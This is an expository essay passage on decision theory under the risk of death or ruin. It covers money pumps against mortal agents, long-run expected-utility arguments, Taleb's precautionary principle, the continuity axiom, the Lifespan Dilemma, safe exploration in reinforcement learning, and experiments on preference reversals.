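An outcome is absorbing if it ends all further trade. Death is absorbing, and so is total ruin for a gambler who stakes everything and loses, if nobody will lend him money for another bet. An absorbing outcome need not be bad, since a person may choose to give up trade permanently, as a monk does when he takes a lifelong vow of poverty.

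### A pump with a mortal victim

Suppose an exploiter collects a fee e each time an agent with circular preferences completes a loop of trades, and the agent has a chance q of dying before each loop. It pays the kth fee with probability (1−q)ᵏ, so its expected total loss is e[(1−q) + (1−q)² + …], which equals e(1−q)/q. If q is 0.01, the agent loses 99 fees on average, though it has about an even chance of dying before the 69th loop. If q is 0.5, it loses one fee on average.

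The agent may also run out of money before it dies. The earlier agent started with 100 units, paid 3 per loop and lost 99 in 33 loops. With a 1% chance of death before each loop, it loses about 84 units on average.

But q is the risk of death per loop, so an exploiter can lower it by trading faster, and mortality protects an agent only if the agent has time for few trades before it dies. Someone who has a 1% chance of dying each year and goes round the loop once a day will pay about 36,000 fees on average.

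None of this affects a pump that needs only one pass, provided the agent lives long enough to complete it. If the professor pays only on the last of three swaps and has a 1% chance of dying before each, he has a 97% chance of paying. If he dies before the last swap, he pays nothing.

An early death can also stop the upfront pump from working, because the pump depends on later offers. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's list of 100,000,002 offers, which begins at just over a million dollars, would take more than three years at one offer a second. If the agent knows it will die in two years, the last offer it hears will still cost about $370,000. It will refuse that offer if it would rather keep A and pay nothing, and by reasoning backwards it will also refuse every earlier offer.

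The money pump against the Allais choices still works if we replace "nothing" with death, because a low ticket has not yet killed the agent when the exploiter makes the second trade. But in the second pair of options, the other 89 tickets also kill the agent, and on those tickets the pump only reduces the agent's estate. An agent that doesn't care about its estate therefore loses only if the ticket is low.

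### Averages that never settle

The long-run argument depends more on survival. Suppose each round pays 1 unit with probability 1−q and otherwise kills the agent, which keeps credit for its earlier gains. The agent collects exactly k units with probability (1−q)ᵏq. The total has a mean of (1−q)/q and a standard deviation of √(1−q)/q, which is always slightly larger than the mean. With q at 0.01, the mean is 99 and the standard deviation is about 99.5.

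The table compares this with a game in which a bad round merely pays nothing.

| Rounds on offer | Average total if a bad round kills | Spread as a share of that average | The same share if a bad round pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 20% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 62.8 | 58% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99 | 100% | 0.3% |
| No limit | 99 | 100.5% | Approaches zero |

More rounds make the result less predictable relative to its average. Armstrong's aggregation proof assumed independent lotteries, but these rounds aren't, because a death in one round cancels the gains from all later rounds. *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* lists a similar assumption, that an agent's earlier choices don't affect which decisions it faces later. Schwarz thought it plausible that this assumption could be weakened, but wasn't sure how.

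Death has this effect even when the bets don't cause it. The earlier bet gains $0.25 on average, with a standard deviation of $1.25. Over a hundred of these bets, the standard deviation of the total is 50% of its average. If the agent instead accepts every bet until it dies, with a 1% chance of death before each, it makes $24.75 on average, with a standard deviation of 112% of that average. However small the risk of death per bet, this percentage stays above 100%, because the agent doesn't know how many bets it will live to make.

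An agent that accepts the bets because they do well in long lives and lose little in short ones is judging the plan separately for each possible length of life and then combining the judgements. The independence axiom permits this step, but Armstrong's argument was supposed to work without that axiom.

A constant risk of death is an extreme assumption, since it makes the standard deviation of the agent's lifespan about as large as the average. If the agent knew that it would live for exactly 10,000 bets, the aggregation proof would apply as before.

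### One exposure and a thousand

Taking a 1 in 1,000 risk of death once leaves you a 99.9% chance of surviving, but taking it 1,000 times leaves you a chance of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) use this arithmetic to argue that society should never risk its own ruin. They say that if one small risk seems reasonable, so does another, and that anyone who keeps accepting them will eventually be ruined with probability 1. They conclude that policy makers should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable. They apply this only to large-scale ruin, such as human extinction, and leave individuals to decide whether to risk their own.

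*Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) shows that an agent with a fixed chance of death in each period will almost surely die, but that it has some chance of surviving for ever if the risks fall fast enough. It has such a chance exactly when the sum of the risks over all periods is finite and no single risk is certain death. If the first risk is 1 in 1,000 and each later one is half the one before, the risks add up to 0.002, and the agent has about a 99.8% chance of never dying.

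If the risk of death at the tth exposure is instead 1/(1,000t), the risks sum to infinity and the agent is certain to die eventually, but it still has a better than even chance of surviving 10³⁰⁰ exposures. We can therefore infer little about any length of time that matters to us from the fact that death is certain in the limit.

Sandberg and Armstrong suggest keeping backup copies in different places and replacing lost copies from the survivors. A death is then absorbing only if every copy is lost at once. Suppose each copy has an independent 10% chance of destruction per period. Keeping one copy in the first period and adding another each time the number of periods doubles gives about an 88% chance of surviving for ever, and needs only 20 copies after a million periods. They point out that in practice the main danger would be a disaster that destroys all the copies together.

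Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin does infinite harm because it lasts for ever, so no finite gain can justify any chance of it. But when every round already carries the same risk of death, the average length of the future is finite. It was 99 rounds in the earlier example. The rule is also hard to use, because a 1 in 1,000 risk and a 1 in 1,000,000 risk would have the same infinite expected harm, so expected harm alone would give no reason to prefer the smaller risk. Taleb and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by treating certain risks as practically zero, but someone then has to decide which risks are small enough to ignore.

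### Charging a risk with the rest of a life

An expected utility maximiser can take repeated risks seriously without treating death as infinitely bad. To do so, it has to compare lotteries over whole lives, so that the loss from dying includes everything it would otherwise have done.

Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of surviving each round and gains 1 unit of utility for each round it survives. Before a round, somebody offers it a bonus of g units, which it gets only if it survives the round, in return for an extra 1 in 1,000 risk of death. Surviving the round is worth 100 units: 1 for the round itself and an expected 99 for later rounds. The agent should therefore accept if 0.999 × (100 + g) is more than 100, that is, if g is above about 0.1.

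If the agent judges the gamble alone and counts death only as missing the bonus, ignoring the later rounds it would lose, it will accept any bonus, however small. Suppose it accepts 0.05 units every round. It survives 90 rounds on average instead of 99, and gains 1.05 units from each. Its life is worth 94.5 units on average, which is 4.5 fewer than if it had always refused.

A bonus of 0.2 units is large enough. The agent still survives only 90 rounds on average, but its life is now worth 108 units. Taleb and colleagues are right that a reason to take a risk once may also be a reason to take it again. In this example, the smallest acceptable bonus is the same for one exposure as for a policy of accepting every round. But the policy isn't a mistake, because the agent has already taken its shorter life into account.

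The price of the risk depends on how much future the agent has to lose.

| Existing risk of death per round | Average number of rounds ahead | Smallest bonus worth an extra 1 in 1,000 risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.002 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1 |

The safer an agent's life already is, the more it should demand for an extra risk of death. Towards the end of its life, an agent needs less compensation to accept a fatal risk, even if it becomes more cautious about ordinary gambles. Taking the future into account doesn't always make an agent cautious, though, since the gambler in Schwarz's game stakes everything no matter how many rounds remain.

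An absorbing outcome can also make an agent look more cautious than it is. *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* (2026) models an investor whose wealth grows by multiplication. If wealth falls to a threshold, the process stops and the investor gets a fixed residual value. In one comparison, two investors risk the same share of their wealth and get the same sequence of returns, but only the one who starts closer to the threshold crosses it. Far from the threshold, the chance of survival stays close to 1 for a wide range of stakes, but near it the chance falls sharply as the stake rises. The best stake therefore depends on how close the investor is to the threshold.

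For example, suppose a gambler in Schwarz's game must stop betting if their wealth falls below £50. With £1,000, they can stake the Kelly share of one quarter each time and survive ten losses in a row. With £60, a single loss at that share leaves them with £45 and ends the game. If the gambler stakes a quarter of £1,000 but only a tenth of £60, an observer might conclude that the gambler has become more afraid of losses, when only their distance from the threshold has changed.

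### Gambles that nobody repeats

Armstrong thought the largest risks escape the arguments for expected utility. In his October 2009 post *extreme risks when not to use expected utility*, he accepted that people with many investments should go by their expected returns. Those with few investments can get the same effect by pooling them, for example through insurance or index funds.

Pooling helps with some risks of death too. If 10,000 people each play the earlier game with a 1% risk per round, and their deaths are independent, the spread of their combined total is only about 1% of its average. Somebody who cares only about the total can use the average to decide, although each player still dies. But pooling fails if a single event would kill everyone. Armstrong's examples were asteroids, stars exploding nearby, nuclear war and unfriendly AI. He wrote that even if we added up all such risks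 and every other decision of our lives, the distribution of the total would be nowhere near narrow.

Armstrong concluded that we should give up the independence axiom because he thought it treats a widely spread lottery as identical to a sum of narrow ones. As a commenter pointed out, the axiom doesn't imply this. Independence concerns mixtures, such as a coin toss that decides whether you get lottery A or lottery B, whereas Armstrong was writing about getting the results of both. His examples show that the aggregation argument doesn't cover extreme events, which is a reason to look for another argument but not to reject the axiom.

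Armstrong returned to the subject in *In conclusion* in November 2009, after publishing the aggregation proof. He recommended expected utility for nearly all decisions, but held that neither money pumps nor aggregation restricts what you may do about a unique extreme event. He called expected utility "ultimately the correct decision theory", but thought this irrelevant to people who probably won't live long enough to benefit. One of his examples was the Singularity Institute, a charity focused on risks from AI. He believed that the value of its budget rose much faster than the budget itself, so maximizing expected utility might mean spending everything on lottery tickets. He would have been disappointed if the institute had done so. Commenters doubted that extra money was worth so much to the institute, or suggested that it had better ways to raise funds.

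For rare extreme events, Armstrong favoured a rule that penalises large standard deviations. In the October post he had described it as expected utility minus k times the standard deviation, where k shrinks towards zero for situations that often recur. A commenter pointed out that anyone following such a rule would turn down free money. Suppose k is 0.1, and somebody gives you a ticket with a 0.4% chance of winning 1 unit. The average gain is 0.004 units and the standard deviation is about 0.063, so the ticket scores below zero even though you can't lose anything by taking it. Armstrong agreed that refusing it seems absurd, but thought this acceptable when the sums were so small. He also expected k to be much smaller in practice for anyone who had faced many larger gambles.

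That answer doesn't cover the cases the rule was meant for. If we multiply the prize by a billion, the average and the standard deviation also grow a billionfold, and a gamble this large is so rare that k doesn't shrink. A 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a million people, with no cost and no risk to anyone, saves 1,000 lives on average, but the standard deviation is about 31,600. With k at 0.1, the score is about −2,160, so an agent that follows the rule would rather lose 2,000 lives for certain than have this chance. Making that trade once leaves the agent worse off by its own standards, however the gamble would have turned out. Armstrong could avoid this with a different rule, such as risk-weighted expected utility, which never rejects a gamble that can only gain. But his rule shows that a choice can be self-defeating even if nobody will ever repeat it.

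His list of extreme cases includes the Lifespan Dilemma. Somebody offers you an enormously longer life in return for a tiny extra chance of dying within the hour, then repeats the offer with a still longer life. Every deal looks attractive, but if you accept enough of them, you will almost certainly die within the hour. If each deal multiplies your chance of survival by 0.999999, for example, that chance halves after about 693,000 deals.

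Giving up the independence axiom doesn't solve this problem. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it recommends giving up any sure thing for a tiny chance of something good enough. They call it timid if it sometimes allows you to pass up any gain, however large, to avoid a tiny extra risk. A theory that is neither reckless nor timid must violate transitivity. Timid theories tend to require extreme risk aversion, and they can make your best choice depend on events far away in space and time that you can't affect. Reckless theories have problems when value has no upper limit.

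### Learning from mistakes that nobody can undo

Theories of machine learning make a similar assumption that an agent can return to an earlier situation. Researchers often judge a learning agent by its regret, which is how much less reward it collects than if it had followed the best policy from the start. The agent counts as learning successfully if its average regret per step approaches zero.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any error and can therefore try everything. They describe a problem called "Heaven or Hell" in which this assumption fails, because one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which.

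No algorithm can guarantee low regret here. Suppose the high reward is 1 per step and the low reward is 0. If the agent picks the left-hand action with probability x, its expected regret after T steps is about (1−x)T if Heaven is on the left and xT if Heaven is on the right. At least one of these is T/2 or more, so in at least one of the two cases the average regret per step stays at one half or above, however long the agent lives.

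In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), Leike, Lattimore and colleagues prove that an agent's average regret approaches zero under the explicit assumption, among others, that the environment allows recovery from mistakes. Their agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis about its environment at random, in proportion to how probable it considers each one, and acts on it for a while. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that without recovery, even an agent that knows its environment perfectly can have high regret if it gives less weight to later rewards. Suppose an agent gives each step's reward half the weight of the previous one's. It prefers 1 unit now and nothing afterwards, worth 1, to 0.4 units on every step, worth 0.8. After a thousand steps it has collected 1 unit when it could have collected 400.

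Asymptotic optimality is an easier standard to meet. It requires only that the agent eventually do as well as it can from wherever it has ended up, so an agent stuck in a trap can satisfy it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even this standard is dangerous. Their theorem for the strong version of the standard needs these assumptions:

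- The agent is guaranteed to become asymptotically optimal, with probability 1, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate.
- The actual environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action brings the agent ever closer to receiving the maximum reward for ever.
- Destruction remains accessible. Some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed, computable course of action would destroy the agent with at least some probability ε above zero.

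Under these assumptions the agent will be destroyed with probability 1. Cohen and colleagues state the result without the last assumption, so they conclude that the agent will be either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it loses any such opportunity to destroy itself. They compare this to a psychiatric hospital that takes away patients' pens. A person who can't reach any means of self-destruction has also lost many ordinary abilities.

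The proof first shows that the agent must repeat every such course of action infinitely often. Suppose it tries one a hundred times and then gives up on it. Some possible environment looks exactly like the real one up to that point but would give maximum rewards for ever after the 101st attempt. The agent would never get those rewards, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal in that environment, which contradicts the guarantee. The agent must therefore keep repeating even the course of action that might destroy it. Its chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1−ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. If ε is 1%, its chance of surviving a thousand attempts is at most about 1 in 23,000.

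A weaker version of the theorem covers agents that only approach the best possible performance on average over time. It requires the dangerous situation to make up a positive share of all steps in the long run.

The theorem doesn't apply to every expected utility maximiser, because such an agent can decide that it has explored enough. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always pays ½, and the other pays nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is an even chance that the date will never come, and it gives each step 90% of the weight of the one before. Trying the second action once at the start gives an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, another attempt is worth less than 0.46, so the agent stops trying and will never find out if the action starts to pay at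 step 200.

This agent isn't asymptotically optimal, but Cohen and colleagues consider its behaviour reasonable. It weighs what it might learn against what it would give up, just as the agent in the earlier example weighed a bonus against the rest of its life. If the first attempt also carried a risk of death, with no reward afterwards, one attempt would still be better than none as long as that risk was below about 15%. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful.

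An agent can also learn which actions are dangerous from someone who already knows. Cohen and colleagues design an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. In the limit, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and stops asking for help. This approach is only as safe as the mentor, who may avoid some dangerous actions only because they are too complicated or unfamiliar to think of.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. They show that in general an algorithm must either keep asking a mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if an agent could learn the mentor's kind of policy in a setting without catastrophes,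 it can also learn it in this one while asking less and less often.

The 2025 paper extends this result to agents that also want high rewards. It assumes that what an agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, and proves that the agent's average regret, measured against the mentor, approaches zero. But learning may be very slow when situations differ in many ways. The upper bound on total regret grows as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. To halve the bound on average regret, an agent needs 16 times as many steps if n is 1, and about 4 million times as many if n is 10.

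## Must a coherent agent put a price on a risk of death?

An agent that accepts an extra 1 in 1,000 risk of death for a large enough bonus has an exchange rate between survival and everything else. Of the four axioms, only continuity requires such a rate.

Gustafsson introduces the Continuity axiom in *Money-Pump Arguments* with an example about candy bars. Suppose you prefer two candy bars to one, and prefer either to sudden death, but you won't take any risk of sudden death, however small, for a second bar. These preferences violate Continuity, which requires that there be some probability p below 1 such that you would rather have two bars with probability p, and die otherwise, than have one bar for certain.

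The axiom doesn't determine how large the acceptable risk is. Suppose death has a utility of 0, life with one bar has a utility of 1, and a second bar adds a billionth. An agent with these utilities should accept any risk of death below about one in a billion to get the second bar. An agent that would accept no risk above one in 10³⁰ also satisfies the axiom.

Continuity also doesn't imply that a large enough gain would justify any given risk. If death has a utility of 0, your present life has a utility of 1 and no possible life has a utility above 2, then no gain could make a 50% risk of death worth taking.

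### Putting survival first

An agent that refuses every such trade can still have orderly preferences. Let s(X) be its chance of surviving under lottery X, and v(X) the average amount of some other good, such as candy bars or money. A survival-first agent prefers the lottery with the higher s and compares v only when the chances of survival are exactly equal.

This agent satisfies the other three axioms:

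- Completeness: s and v are numbers, so the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: the ranking works like alphabetical order, with s as the first letter and v as the second.
- Independence: replacing X and Y with pX + (1−p)Z and pY + (1−p)Z multiplies the difference between their chances of survival by p, and does the same to the difference between their v values. A positive difference stays positive and a tie stays a tie, so the preference doesn't change.

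A commenter under Armstrong's *Money pumping* called continuity an unimportant technical assumption, because it excludes only preferences like these, in which one good matters only when options are tied on another. Another commenter added that a continuous theory can usually match such preferences almost perfectly. For example, an agent that values its survival at 10³⁰ candy bars will act as if survival always came first, unless the difference in risk is extremely small.

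An agent that puts survival first, and uses its other preferences only to break ties, would behave oddly. Almost anything you do changes your chance of survival slightly, so exact ties hardly ever occur. The agent wouldn't walk to the kitchen for a second candy bar if walking were even slightly more dangerous than sitting still. It would spend its whole life minimising its risk of death, and its taste for candy would almost never affect what it did.

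### Almost a money pump

The survival-first agent behaves strangely, but it isn't exploitable. Its preferences are transitive, so it is immune to strong pumps. Armstrong added a note to *Money pumping* saying that his result about weak pumps doesn't need continuity either, as long as independence takes the form used in his proof. The agent satisfies that form, so no weak pump is certain to work on it.

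Gustafsson accepts this point about a similar rule, Stochastic Leximin, which compares lotteries by the chance of the worst outcome, then by the chance of the next worst, and so on. The rule violates only continuity, and no money pump can force a sure loss on an agent that follows it.

He therefore offers something slightly weaker. Suppose the agent holds a lottery that gives it two candy bars but carries a one in a million risk of death. It would give up half a bar to remove the risk, because it prefers one and a half bars for certain to any lottery that might kill it. It would give up the same half bar if the risk were one in 10³⁰. An expected utility maximiser would give up less and less as the risk shrank, but this agent would always give up at least a fixed amount. The exploiter therefore gains half a bar by removing a risk that almost certainly would not have killed the agent.

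Gustafsson gives a matching money pump against agents that would pay a fixed price for any chance, however small, of something much better. It also works against the survival-first agent. Even if that agent cared a little about its estate, when about to die it would give up the whole estate for a cure with a one in 10³⁰ chance of working.

Both pumps need only one trade, and nobody has to reverse it. But they rely on a new principle, that you shouldn't accept an offer if it is arbitrarily likely to leave you with a worse version of what you could have kept. Gustafsson concedes that this may be less plausible than the principle that you shouldn't give something up for what you could have for free. Whenever the risk is above zero, the agent gets something in return for its half bar. It would get nothing in return only if the risk were exactly zero, and in that case it wouldn't give up the half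 bar.

Someone might also defend the agent by saying that it cares infinitely more about survival than about candy. Gustafsson answers that it would then accept any finite loss for the tiniest improvement in its chances of survival, which seems fanatical. In a footnote, though, he grants that infinite differences in preference may justify such behaviour, and says that his argument seems compelling for agents without them. The argument therefore doesn't refute the survival-first agent, which is defined by such a difference. The better objection is that hardly anybody, on reflection, wants to give up everything else in life for tiny reductions in risk.

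### A hospital with a fixed budget

Yudkowsky argues for putting a price on life in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, starting from an experiment from 2000 reported in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. Participants read about Robert, a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other needs, such as better equipment. Most were angry at Robert for even considering the question, though better equipment presumably saves lives too.

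Yudkowsky gives Robert a budget of $100 million and a long list of options, including these:

| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygiene training for nurses | $10,000 | 100 on average | $100 |
| Dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | $33,333 |
| Liver transplant | $1 million | 1 | $1 million |

Suppose Robert spends a million dollars on the transplant, which saves one life, and turns down ten dialysis machines, which would have saved 30 lives for the same money. In general, if he pays *a* dollars per life on one treatment and could pay a smaller amount *b* on another, moving *M* dollars saves *M*/*b* − *M*/*a* more lives. If no such move is possible, there is a cut-off price such that he has funded everything that costs less per life and rejected everything that costs more. He needn't have a number in mind, and often a range of prices will fit his decisions.

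The options have to be small compared with the budget, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. Suppose Robert has $1 million left and can either buy a scanner for $1 million that saves ten people or open a clinic for $600,000 that saves eight. He should buy the scanner because it saves more people, even though it costs $100,000 per life and the clinic costs only $75,000. No single price per life fits this choice.

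The argument also assumes that Robert doesn't care about money at all, so his price per life only compares different ways of saving lives, not lives with other things he might enjoy. If he also liked new carpets but would never let a patient die for them, he could still spend the whole budget at a consistent price per life. Robert is a survival-first agent on behalf of his patients, and he passes the test. The hospital example therefore shows that paying different amounts for the same benefit is wasteful, but it doesn't support continuity.

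Part of this reasoning also applies to the risks a person takes with their own life. Suppose you spend $1,000 on a safety feature that lowers your risk of dying by 10 in a million, and turn down other precautions that cost $10 for each one-in-a-million reduction. With the same money, you could have lowered your risk by 100 in a million. Your chances improve as soon as you rearrange the spending, so you don't have to survive a long series of dangers to benefit.

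But Robert can also set one patient's death against the survival of thirty others. When he trains nurses, he can be fairly confident that the number of lives saved will be close to the average. Nobody else's survival makes up for losing your own life, and because you have only one, you can aim for a better chance of surviving but can't expect the average result.

An agent that faces only one risk of death has no other choices to rearrange. Suppose it refuses $10,000 to take a 1 in 1,000 risk of death and never gets another such offer. It may value its life at more than $10 million, or it may refuse to trade its life at any price. Its choice is consistent with both, and it wastes nothing in either case.

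### Bets that pay out after death

It is also hard to learn from an agent's bets how likely it thinks it is to die. Yudkowsky explains the usual method with tickets that pay $1 if some event happens. The price in dollars at which an agent would buy or sell such a ticket is supposed to equal its probability for the event. If its prices for a ticket on the event happening and a ticket on the event not happening don't add up to $1, somebody can make a guaranteed profit by trading with the agent.

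Suppose the event is the agent's death this year, the agent pays for its tickets at the end of the year, and money is worth nothing to it once it is dead. It would pay nothing for a ticket that pays $1 if it dies. It would pay anything up to $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if it lives, since it won't miss the money if it dies. The two prices add up to $1, so nobody can make a guaranteed profit. But the agent would name the same prices whether it thought its chance of dying was 1% or 90%.

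Yudkowsky says betting arguments stand in for a longer story in which we assume only that you prefer more apples to fewer, but a dead agent has no such preference.

Utility is state-dependent when the value of a prize to an agent depends on the state of the world in which the agent receives it. Let p be the agent's probability of dying, and let a dollar after its death be worth k times as much to it as a dollar while it is alive. If the bet is small, the most the agent would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if it dies is x dollars, where pk(1−x) = (1−p)x, so x = pk/(pk + 1 − p). If p is 10%, x varies with k as follows.

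| Value of a dollar after death (k) | Price of a ticket that pays $1 on death |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 0.5 | 5.3 cents |
| 1 | 10 cents |
| 2 | 18.2 cents |

The last row might describe a parent whose family would need money more after losing the parent's wages. An agent that values money equally in both states and puts its chance of dying at 5.3% would name the same price as the agent in the second row. No other money bet on survival would distinguish these two agents, because choices about such bets depend only on each state's probability multiplied by the value of money in that state. Halving the value of money in one state and doubling the odds of that state would leave every choice the same.

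We can measure how likely an agent thinks it is to die, without knowing how it values money after death, by comparing two risks of death. Suppose the agent faces a dangerous operation, and we offer to replace that danger with a draw from an urn of 100 tickets, some of them fatal, with everything else the same. If it would accept the draw with three fatal tickets but not with five, it thinks the operation has roughly a 3% to 5% chance of killing it. This assumes that the agent doesn't mind whether the operation or the draw kills it.

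State-dependent utility also means that a coherent agent needn't pay the same price for each unit of risk. Suppose the utility of wealth is its square root if the agent lives, and zero if it dies. Somebody is about to fire a six-chamber revolver at the agent once, and it can pay to have one bullet removed. Removing a bullet raises its chance of survival by one sixth whether the gun holds one bullet or five. But it would pay up to 31% of its wealth if there is one bullet and up to 75% if there are five, because with five it probably won't live to spend the money it keeps.

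### The devil's 50,000 offers

An agent that accepts some risks of death for a better life faces the Lifespan Dilemma when the possible gains are enormous. Beckstead and Thomas give a similar case with exact numbers. You are on your deathbed, with no afterlife. God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you 10 years but works with probability 0.999, then for one that gives you 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Within an hour you have made 50,000 swaps, and you die that night.

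| Swaps made | Years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | Just under 50% |
| 2,302 | 10²³⁰² | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | About 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

Beckstead and Thomas correctly put the final chance at less than one in 10²¹. Each swap multiplies the average number of years by 10 × 0.999 = 9.99, so an agent that maximises the average accepts every offer.

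The agent never gets an earlier ticket back, so this isn't a money pump. The agent doesn't need a long series of trades either. If it prefers each ticket to the one before, and its preferences are transitive, it would swap the first for the last in a single trade, so looking ahead gives it no reason to stop partway.

An agent that never stops is reckless in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, and they show that it has other strange preferences. We can choose longer and longer lives so that the agent prefers a ½ chance of the second to the first for certain, a ¼ chance of the third to the second for certain, and so on. A single gamble can combine these chances, giving the second life with probability ½, the third with probability ¼, and so on without end. The agent prefers this gamble to each possible result, so whatever it wins, it would rather play again than keep what it won.

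Beckstead and Thomas also prove that if endless life is better than any finite life, a reckless agent prefers any chance of an endless life to the certainty of a finite one. They note that this violates continuity. If an agent satisfies all four axioms and endless life is a possible outcome, endless life has some finite utility. Every finite life has less, so the utility of finite lives has an upper limit, and the agent will refuse one of the devil's offers. Continuity therefore prevents the agent from accepting every risk of death, although it also requires the agent to accept some.

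For example, suppose the utility of y more years of life is y/(y + 100), which never reaches 1, and death has a utility of 0. The agent accepts five swaps, which gives it a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years. It refuses the sixth, and would refuse another 0.1% reduction in its chances however many years it was offered.

Bounded utility has problems of its own. Beckstead and Thomas compare two coin tosses. One gives you 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives you 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and two hours of misery on tails. If the utility of 10¹⁰ happy years is already close enough to the upper bound, you should choose the first toss, giving up an even chance of a far longer life to avoid an even chance of one more hour of misery.

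The limit seems even less plausible when the goods are other people's lives. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of switching on, and saves 1,000 people if it does. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a series of changes to it. Each change multiplies the number saved by ten, except in the same 1% of the cases where the machine switches on, when it saves one person fewer than before. Every change looks like a great improvement. After a thousand changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people, but saves nobody in that 1% of cases. A theory that respects transitivity and considers the original machine no worse than the final one has to reject at least one of the changes.

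If total value has an upper limit, distant events can also affect which choice is best. If enough good things had happened in other galaxies, ending extreme poverty on Earth would count for almost nothing. Russell examines this argument in connection with "separability" principles, which say that the best option doesn't depend in strange ways on distant places and times. Beckstead and Thomas admit that the argument may be weaker when an agent considers only its own good. Boredom might also make extra years of one's own life less valuable, though they doubt it. Bounded utility therefore seems easiest to defend in the case considered here, where an agent risks its own life.

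The agent could instead ignore very small probabilities. If it ignores any chance below 1 in 100,000 and otherwise maximises the average, it still accepts 11,507 swaps and almost certainly dies that night. It then refuses the next offer, which would reduce its remaining chance of survival by 0.1%, no matter how many extra years it would gain. A higher threshold would stop it sooner, but Beckstead and Thomas doubt that any threshold would rule out all the objectionable gambles and no others. A survival-first agent refuses the first offer, but it would also refuse if the extra risk were one in 10³⁰.

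Giving up transitivity allows the agent to prefer each ticket to the one before and still prefer the first ticket to the last. Beckstead and Thomas don't discuss this option in depth, though they think their argument gives people some reason to take it more seriously. But these preferences form a cycle, which the devil can exploit just as the dean did. After 50,000 swaps, he offers a ticket that guarantees one year of life less a day. The agent accepts, and ends up with a day less than if it had kept its first ticket. Nobody uses a ticket until the trading is over, so the risk of death doesn't interrupt the trades.

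*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) responds to Beckstead and Thomas by treating decision theory as a tool we can set aside when it leads to paradox, since people managed without it for most of history. Violating the theory therefore isn't always irrational, on this view. But someone who sets it aside still has to accept or refuse each ticket. If they stop after ten swaps, they have turned down a life ten times as long to avoid a 0.1% reduction in their chances, and they still need a reason for stopping there.

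## Do people and AI systems become more coherent when they trade repeatedly?

Experimenters have tried the dean's scheme on real people, mostly using an inconsistency that psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971. People considered pairs of bets with similar average values: a safe bet with a good chance of a small prize, and a long shot with a small chance of a large prize. Many chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) traces the comparison of choices with valuations under risk back to research on these "preference reversals".

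A preference reversal can expose you to a strong money pump. Suppose you prefer the safe bet to the long shot, but you would pay $6 for the long shot and sell the safe bet for $4. An exploiter sells you the long shot for $6, trades you the safe bet for it, and then buys the safe bet back for $4. You have lost $2, and the exploiter can repeat the trades.

### Explaining the pump and running it

In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants (73%) priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was much rarer, so careless answers are an unlikely explanation. These bets were imaginary, but the reversals persisted in 1973 when Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where gamblers risked their own money. The casino experiment measured reversals but didn't put the gamblers through a loop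 of trades.

Explaining a money pump to people doesn't always make them more coherent. A commenter under *Expected utility without the independence axiom* linked to an interview with one of Lichtenstein's subjects, who preferred bet B to bet A but priced A at 550 and B at 400. An exploiter could sell him A for 550, trade him B for A, and buy B back for 401, making 149 each time. The subject conceded that his reasoning wasn't very good, but he kept his answers. Another commenter thought he might have believed that the rules capped his price for B at 400. He was also discussing the trades rather than making them.

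Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu ran a money pump on participants in 1990. When a participant's prices and choices conflicted, they traded with that participant for real money, and traded again if the conflict remained. Most of these conflicts disappeared within a few rounds. The trades were real, repeated and reversible, so this experiment comes closest to the situation the coherence argument describes.

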